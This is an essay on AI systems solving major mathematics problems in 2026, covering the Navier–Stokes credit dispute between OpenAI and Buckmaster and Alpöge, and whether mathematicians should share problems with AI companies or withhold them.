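Tao posted his warning about rumours on the day OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for determining whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The official statement allows four kinds of answer, and in two of them a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Without viscosity, the equations become the Euler equations, and answering a similar question about those seemed a natural step towards the full problem.

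Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on this family of problems for almost a year. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and made their breakthrough on 15 August. They proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth external force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company came to work on the same subject. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes. They set an unreleased model to work on all the problems still open. The model ran as many agents, copies that can use tools and exchange messages, and separate groups received different versions of each question. Nearly 100 agents settled the Euler question for the case with no external force in about 50 hours.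 OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, and a group of roughly 10,000 found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

OpenAI contacted the pair on 6 September. It says it still believed that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered to announce the results together. The conversations went badly. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Euler result on the night of 7 September, in what Willison (2026) calls a hastily published version. OpenAI published the next day.

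Buckmaster gave his account in a public statement. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the talks for OpenAI, replied on X, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman supported Bubeck. The table compares their accounts, drawing on Willison, OpenAI's announcement and TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

| Question | Buckmaster | OpenAI | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
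| What prompted the effort? | OpenAI's first prompt came after information about the pair's work had reached it | Rumours that Anthropic had solved two Millennium problems | The rumours came first, but the accounts differ on how much they revealed |
| How much did people help? | More than the "very little" that Bubeck had claimed | Staff steered the agents but had no research-level expertise in fluids | People chose the problems, moved agents and passed on useful results |
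| Did anyone at OpenAI read the pair's drafts? | He doesn't know | Neither researchers nor agents saw the work before its release | Nobody has produced evidence that they did |
| Did the drafts help to train the model? | He asked and got no answer | Unlikely, but OpenAI cannot rule out that de-identified data helped | Unknown |
| Did Bubeck want Alpöge's name removed? | Yes, he said so twice | Bubeck says he meant only a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof | The two men contradict each other about private calls |
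| Did Bubeck threaten Buckmaster's career? | Yes | Bubeck says he chose his words badly, and has apologised | Bubeck made a remark about his career |

The most serious question is whether OpenAI's model benefited from the drafts that Buckmaster says the pair had put into Codex. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI may train on what people type into personal accounts unless they opt out, but excludes business accounts by default. Training on the drafts was therefore possible in principle. According to TNW, it would help settle the matter to know which accounts the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs show.

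The similarity between the two projects is weak evidence that OpenAI copied anything. Both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's agents could have found earlier work on that strategy in their stored copy of the internet. OpenAI had also given the agents all four versions of the question, including those with an external force. The two Euler results differ, since the pair's has an external force and OpenAI's does not. The drafts could still have had some influence, but the resemblance can be explained without it.

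Tao's fear does not depend on the drafts, because by OpenAI's own account a rumour was enough to start the effort, and the company had a proof four days later. The ordinary rewards of mathematics did not limit OpenAI's spending. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reported that its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", and OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize. The company wanted to show how far its models had advanced, and few academics could compete with a rival that has that motive and that much computing power.

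OpenAI was more generous with academic credit. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge offered the pair "all the academic accolades", and Altman says the company offered to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster declined. The offer shows that the two sides mostly wanted different things, because a company that wants a demonstration does not need authorship.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shared their strategy and lost the chance to finish the work themselves. "We're a little bit in shock," Córdoba told Scientific American. But they received credit. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Their case suggests that credit depends a good deal on how an idea becomes known. A paper gives its authors a dated public record, unlike a conversation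 or a draft in a company's software.

### When sharing a problem pays

One advantage of sharing a problem is that an expert may check progress on it within hours. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how a contributor named van Doorn posted partial progress on a question about whole numbers with no repeated prime factors to a website about Erdős's problems. Tao replied the same day, claiming to have found a flaw, but after a rapid exchange he accepted that the argument was right.

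The following illustration, with invented numbers, weighs such help against the risk of losing the problem. A doctoral student has a 50% chance of solving her problem if she keeps it to herself. Discussing it openly would raise that to 60%, but a company may then hear of it and solve it first, with probability *r*. Suppose that keeping quiet is completely safe, and that the student gets nothing if the company wins. Sharing improves her chances only if

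0.6 × (1 − *r*) > 0.5,

which means that *r* must be below one in six, or about 17%. A modest risk of losing the race therefore cancels a substantial benefit.

Sharing is worth a greater risk when the student needs more help. If discussion would raise her chance of success from 10% to 20%, sharing is worthwhile as long as the risk is below 50%. Secrecy is therefore most tempting for people who are already close to a solution, and their ideas may be the most useful to others.

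Keeping quiet isn't safe if the problem is already in the literature. If a company has a 10% chance of solving it anyway, the student's chance without sharing falls to 45%, and sharing improves her chance if the total risk is below 25%. This case is probably more realistic for many thesis problems. A company that runs a model on thousands of published problems can find hers without being told about it, so keeping quiet protects only her new ideas about the problem.

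Nobody knows the value of *r*, but OpenAI's success rate of about 9% in October gives a rough idea of how often a company succeeds when it tries many problems. A student whose problem faced only that risk would still be better off sharing it. But the risk grows as models improve, and it is presumably much higher for a problem that a company singles out, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.

The student's calculation also leaves out the benefit to others who would learn from what she shared. She may be right to keep quiet even when her field would gain from her openness. She may also keep quiet because she overestimates the risk, since one famous case is easier to remember than thousands of problems that models failed to solve.

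### What has changed so far

Evidence that mathematicians have become more secretive is still anecdotal. In October Buckmaster wrote that senior mathematicians have a responsibility to protect the ideas of graduate students and postdocs. He accused AI companies of strip-mining unpublished work, private notes and grant applications while competing against their own customers. The accusation goes well beyond what he has been able to show in his own case, but it indicates how one prominent mathematician now sees the risk, and younger colleagues may take his advice.

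Some people have responded by sharing more. In *AIM*, Colbrook (2026) announced a public list of open problems in applied mathematics, each with a precise statement, its motivation and references. Anyone can post a proposed proof, and Colbrook hopes that students and early-career researchers will use the list to shape what the field does next. He launched it less than a month after Tao warned that people might stop sharing. We can't infer what most mathematicians are doing from one such list, though, and those who now keep their problems to themselves are unlikely to say so.

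Motivation may have suffered too. In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) describes a student who came to her office the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement and said, "I really need some therapy." Another student told her they no longer felt like putting in any effort because the models could do everything "with just a prompt". Two students are too few to generalize from, and neither mentioned changing their plans.

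Gowers's group in Cambridge has tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. He says language models can now prove such theorems without insights from that research, so the group has lost one of its main motivations. He still considers it valuable to study how people prove theorems, but for what it could reveal about human thinking.

The clearest change is that mathematicians have begun revising a company's papers. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt et al., 2026) invites students, professors and enthusiasts to improve the papers in OpenAI's October release, which can be hard to follow and often lack citations, and asks for volunteers to review the revisions. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) points out that this work normally falls to whoever proves the theorem. An author has to explain which steps are new, credit earlier ideas and improve poor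 explanations, or a journal sends the paper back. OpenAI didn't publish through a journal, so it could announce its results and leave much of that work to others.

The effects on thesis topics and jobs are less clear. A supervisor has good reason to avoid giving a student a problem that a model might solve before she finishes her degree, but it is not known how many supervisors now choose differently. Ranade worries that there may be fewer jobs for her students and that too few of them will want to train for the jobs that remain. *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026) predicts instead that demand will grow. Sahai recalls fellow undergraduates who gave up research mathematics because they understood new ideas more slowly than the best students, and he thinks that AI will soon make every mathematician feel unable to keep up. If so, slowness would be a poor reason to turn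 anyone away. Testing these predictions would take several years of data on applications and hiring.

### Credit for explaining

If being first to a proof no longer shows much, universities could reward something else. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who runs 3Blue1Brown, proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations". He wants mathematicians to define the term more firmly and to credit a new and compelling explanation much as they have credited a new proof of an open problem. He also thinks this would help outsiders, who may otherwise conclude that a machine that writes proofs has made mathematicians obsolete.

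Buckmaster compares mathematics with chess. Chess engines have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet chess is thriving, partly because people enjoy watching humans play. In his view, nobody will watch two Fields medallists prove a theorem on a livestream, but human understanding will keep mathematics relevant.

Such credit would also make it less risky to share problems. In the illustration, the student got nothing if a company solved her problem first. Suppose instead she could explain the company's proof and earn 30% of the credit she would have received for solving the problem herself. Sharing would then be worthwhile as long as the chance of a company solving it first was below one in three, twice the earlier threshold. If an explanation earned half as much credit as a solution, sharing would be worthwhile however likely that was.

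Explanations are harder to judge than proofs. Tao notes in *Math 2.0* that mathematicians disagree about which mathematics is interesting but broadly agree on whether a proof is correct and complete. A hiring committee can therefore rely on a theorem without understanding it, but experts may reasonably disagree about whether an explanation is illuminating. Committees already make such judgements about lectures and research plans, but would have to give these judgements much more weight. Models could also learn to write good explanations, which would then be no better than theorems as evidence of a mathematician's ability.

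Work other than proving theorems already struggles for recognition. One example is mathematical illustration, which uses computer graphics and other media to make abstract ideas visible. In *Illustration beyond Proof*, Stange and Harriss (2026) suggest that other mathematicians could learn from its difficulties in establishing itself as a discipline. They met other mathematicians, historians, artists and educators in Paris in January to discuss what would make an illustration rigorous, and the *Notices* has accepted their article on the subject. Such standards would give committees a firmer basis than taste for judging this kind of work. Until committees adopt them, a student who shares her problem and sees a company solve it first cannot rely on getting credit for explaining the answer.

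## Would withholding problems change anything?

Withholding a problem may protect one student's ideas, but mathematicians who refuse together hope to slow the companies down or push them into offering better terms. They might achieve neither and leave the public with less reliable information about AI. The outcome depends largely on what the companies can get elsewhere.

### A proposal to starve the models

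The most sweeping proposal covers all new mathematics, not only test problems. In *We could starve AI* (30 July 2026), Emanuele Viola suggested that mathematicians "stop feeding" AI. He wants new papers to appear in forms that people can read but companies cannot easily collect. His model is the Internet Archive, where visitors can read a book on screen but not easily download it.

Viola argues that models can do mathematics only because mathematicians gave away the papers used to train them. If mathematicians stopped sharing their work, a model would keep what it had learned but fall behind on new lines of research, in which each paper builds on the last. Mathematicians would then be in a "position of strength" as keepers of knowledge, and could reconsider their decision after a while. Viola offers this as an option for people who fear AI's impact. He is not so worried himself, because models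 have helped him little with problems in computational complexity.

Withholding problems would take time to have any effect. Adamczewski and Bloom note that none of the models they had evaluated by late October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026. GPT-6 Astra could therefore have solved the same Erdős problems even if mathematicians had withheld every new paper from the day Viola posted. Companies can also extend a line of research on their own. Leech and colleagues found that four papers in OpenAI's October release cite the result on the zeta function from the same release.

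A restricted paper is also hard to keep private, because a company needs only one copy. Suppose 100 people read a paper, and each has a 1% chance of pasting it into a chatbot or posting it openly. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Viola's plan would considerably weaken open access. Free preprints let a student without a good library read new work on the day it appears. Under the plan she could still read it, but she would find it harder to search, save or share. *Mathematicians need to act* (Chu, 2026) lists this free exchange among the values that AI threatens, so mathematicians would give up part of what they wanted to protect.

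AI companies may need new material from mathematicians more than they need published papers. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes that training on the literature and on forums gave disappointing results, according to practitioners he does not name. Companies then commissioned new material from mathematicians. If he is right, refusing those commissions would hurt a company more than withholding papers would, without depriving other readers of anything.

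### What companies can use instead

If mathematicians withheld their unpublished problems, AI companies could still try many public ones. The website erdosproblems.com listed 652 open problems when its curator, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, chose some for a benchmark in August 2026. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of open problems stated in Lean. Anyone can download a problem from it and have a computer check a proposed proof.

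Published papers contain many more, since authors often state conjectures they cannot prove. OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems for its October release, more than ten times as many as FrontierMath's four tiers ever contained.

Computers can also prepare problems in bulk. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a benchmark of 492 conjectures that software translated into Lean from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on number patterns. A company can even have one model invent statements for another to prove or disprove. It is unclear how interesting such problems are. That may not matter much for training, where a reliable check on each answer is useful in itself, but solving them would impress few mathematicians.

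Finally, AI companies employ mathematicians. In September, OpenAI said that the pace of its model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. That problem had been public since 1859, so Anthropic did not need anyone to supply it.

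These sources are good substitutes for supplied problems when a company wants many hard questions. They are less useful for showing outsiders that a model can handle something unfamiliar. A published problem may already be partly solved in the literature, and outsiders have little reason to trust a test written by the company's own staff.

### Benchmarks made of open problems

Epoch AI has built two benchmarks that need no secret answers. The first, FrontierMath: Open Problems, had 50 problems at the end of July. Most ask for an object that a verifier can check, such as the Hadamard matrix of order 668. Epoch AI tests each verifier on variants of the problem with known solutions, then runs every model on each problem four times. Some verifiers accept strong evidence instead of proof. For example, a program that factored certain huge numbers faster than experts think possible with current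 methods would almost certainly be using a new idea, even if nobody had proved that the idea always works.

A solved problem leaves the benchmark, so Epoch reports individual solutions and gives models no percentage score. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced the first solution by AI in March 2026. It settled a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Brian had expected a solution to merit publication in a specialist journal, but Epoch no longer considered the problem notable enough and removed it in July. The solutions to the Hadamard and M23 problems followed in August.

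The second benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 conjectures stated in Lean. A model can solve a conjecture by proving or disproving it. A program called Comparator confirms that the proof addresses the exact original statement without adding assumptions, then rechecks every step.

One of the 68, for example, concerns sets of numbers in which any two different selections have different sums, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Doubling in this way gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest member is 2^(*n*−1). Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest member of any set with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no, because for any fraction, however small, some such set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^*n*. Epoch had no answer to compare this with, but Comparator could verify the disproof. The successful attempt in the main run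 cost $405, above the benchmark's $300 limit, so Epoch did not count it towards the score.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures in Epoch's official run. Epoch also made many extra attempts with larger budgets and different settings. The model solved five conjectures across all of Epoch's attempts, which cost more than $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom list 17 conjectures that people or AI systems had solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release that month. Those 17 are not a 25% score for any model, because they come from different systems with different budgets, and at the time only OpenAI could run the model behind its release.

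If mathematicians refused to supply problems, both collections would still be available, but neither could exist without mathematicians' judgement. Bloom had earlier criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, because its problems vary hugely in difficulty and many of those that AI solved were obscure. He chose the 68 problems for their interest and apparent difficulty. He also checked that the 17 translations into Lean made by software were faithful. If he had refused, Epoch could still have copied the list, but it would have had to find someone else to judge which problems mattered.

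### How many people would have to refuse

Suppose that 10,000 people could write good test problems and a company needs only 100 of them. A boycott would work only if at least 9,901 people refused, which is just over 99%.

It is realistic to assume that the company needs 100 mathematicians. A little over 60 wrote the original FrontierMath problems, and about 30 went to the Berkeley meeting for Tier 4. If all 1,008 people who had joined the Association for Human Mathematics by 21 October were among the 10,000, almost 9,000 others would remain, about 90 times as many as the company needs.

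In a specialty of 20 people where three contributors are enough, withholding works only if at least 18 refuse, since 17 refusals would still leave three. Although 90% is a very high share, 18 people can meet in one room. They probably know one another, and each would notice if a colleague broke the agreement.

A small group is also more likely to fall short of the company's needs by chance. The table assumes that each person decides independently and refuses with the same probability.

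| Chance that each person refuses | Average number still willing, of 10,000 | Chance that fewer than three of 20 are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 21% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 68% |
| 95% | 500 | 92% |

If nine in ten people refuse, the company still has ten times as many general contributors as it needs, but it will probably have too few specialists in the small field. Refusal may therefore limit the company's access to narrow expertise more than the number of problems it can collect.

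A partial boycott could still raise the price of problems. If scarcity had raised Epoch's top fee tenfold, the original 300 FrontierMath problems would have cost $3 million instead of $300,000. That would be a serious expense for an academic test, but less serious for a company that spent millions on the Navier–Stokes effort alone. Higher fees would also tempt some people to abandon the boycott.

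Some evidence suggests that specialists' help affects what models can do. Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in January 2026 that models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. He suspected that OpenAI's own experts had made its models stronger in optimisation. By the end of November, AI had produced two of the year's most celebrated results in number theory. Either the companies had found enough specialists or they had needed fewer than Litt's explanation suggests. Specialists who want to use their scarcity as leverage may have to act before a company hires a few of their colleagues.

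### Pressure and conscience

These calculations matter to people who refuse in order to change what companies do. Like striking workers, they should be able to say what they want and when they would cooperate again. Viola's proposal is of this kind, since it would let mathematicians reassess from a stronger position. People who refuse as a matter of conscience don't need their refusal to influence companies, and better terms may not change their minds.

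Chu gives reasons of both kinds. Chu argues that AI companies need mathematicians to validate proofs, work for them and lend them prestige, and compares refusal with the solidarity of a union. Chu also feels a debt to mentors and friends, and would happily give up language models for good if that helped preserve their community. But Chu predicts that mathematics will probably change forever "no matter what we do", and that companies will keep proving new results anyway.

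The two motives can lead to different choices. A mathematician who refuses in order to apply pressure gives up fees and influence, so if refusing has no effect, she may do better to negotiate. If she refuses on grounds of conscience, she has acted on her principles whether or not anything changes, though she may still regret refusing if the public ends up less well informed.

Mathematicians have no union to coordinate a refusal. Each person who refuses gives up whatever they would have gained, such as the $7,500 that Epoch paid for a Tier 4 problem, while any benefit goes to everyone. Chu wants professional norms that would discourage colleagues from supplying problems when others refuse. Such norms seem more likely to work among 20 specialists than among 10,000 people scattered across universities and companies.

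### If companies choose their own tests

Even if careful mathematicians withdrew from testing altogether, companies could not easily pass off a false theorem as true. Collas points out that mathematicians can check a published proof without asking the company for access to its model or computers. In most other sciences, researchers need a company's permission to check its claims about its AI. Lean makes proofs easier to check, but people still have to confirm that the formal statements match the original questions. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet done this four days after OpenAI's October release.

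If mathematicians withheld problems, outsiders would know less about how hard problems are and how often AI systems solve them. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI system on all 353 statements about Erdős problems then available in Formal Conjectures. The system solved nine, but several of these were parts or variants of a problem, and it had unambiguously solved only four of Erdős's problems. A company could truthfully advertise the nine. Only somebody who knows the problems can explain why four is the better figure, and readers are more likely to believe that person if she doesn't work for the company.

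Independent testers also publish comparisons that a company has little reason to make. First Proof reported that its direct test of OpenAI's latest model cost $117 in June and $36 in October, while the number of correct answers rose from five to seven. ProofCouncil scored higher but cost far more, and the organisers fear that limited access to computing could become a barrier to basic research. Companies could measure the same things privately and publish only the figures they chose.

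Collas sees a conflict of interest in the present arrangement, because the companies that produce the scores also profit from improving them. He thinks a result such as OpenAI's ten theorems in August is good evidence of ability only as long as an independent community can assess it. His argument gives mathematicians a reason to keep testing models, but not for the companies. They can referee for an independent test while refusing all commissions from OpenAI.

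### What refusal and conditional supply have achieved

Mathematicians can set conditions for supplying problems, such as keeping ownership or withholding solutions. Such conditions have produced some visible results, including Tier 4's holdout set and Epoch's sole ownership of its open-problems collection. OpenAI paid for access to the collection's verifiers even though it could not own the problems or get exclusive rights to use them.

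First Proof's requirement that every entrant's answers and logs be published is stricter, but OpenAI and later Anthropic accepted it. Both companies presumably thought a good result in a respected test was worth the risk of a bad one. Organisers have bargaining power because their tests are respected, and a company could not easily get the same respect for a test written by its own staff.

Refusing to contribute has had less visible effect so far. Slow recruitment for Tier 4 led Epoch to hold a paid meeting, but the reluctance had little to do with principle. The Association for Human Mathematics had existed for less than a month when it urged all mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. No company has clearly changed its terms in response, though the boycott has had little time to cause shortages.

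Public criticism has had some effect without either approach. Hairer writes that AGMAI was originally prompted by OpenAI's response to the Fields medallists' declaration. Nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration by then, and it did not ask anyone to withhold work. Collas notes that OpenAI's August announcement also followed some of the Leiden Declaration's standards. For example, the company declined to claim human authorship, but the manuscript named nobody whom readers could contact about the mathematics.

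OpenAI turned down AGMAI's request to stop testing internal models, and Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis came later. AGMAI's advice had less force because it had no problems to withhold and could not exclude either company from a test.

Mathematicians who refuse to share problems might strengthen the position of those who negotiate. A condition gives a mathematician leverage only if the company believes they will otherwise refuse, and a public list of colleagues who have already refused makes this easier to believe. The two groups can also undermine each other. If those who care most about ownership and consent refuse to take part, the company will negotiate with people who ask for less.

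In October 2026, thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss the future of research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with industry, "guided by the mathematics community". It also calls for preserving ways of contributing to mathematics that don't depend on AI. Its ten main recommendations do not cover what mathematicians should do if a company ignores their guidance. First Proof, which plans its next test for the first half of January 2027, could respond by excluding from its tests any company that won't accept its rules. That company would then have no First Proof score to advertise.
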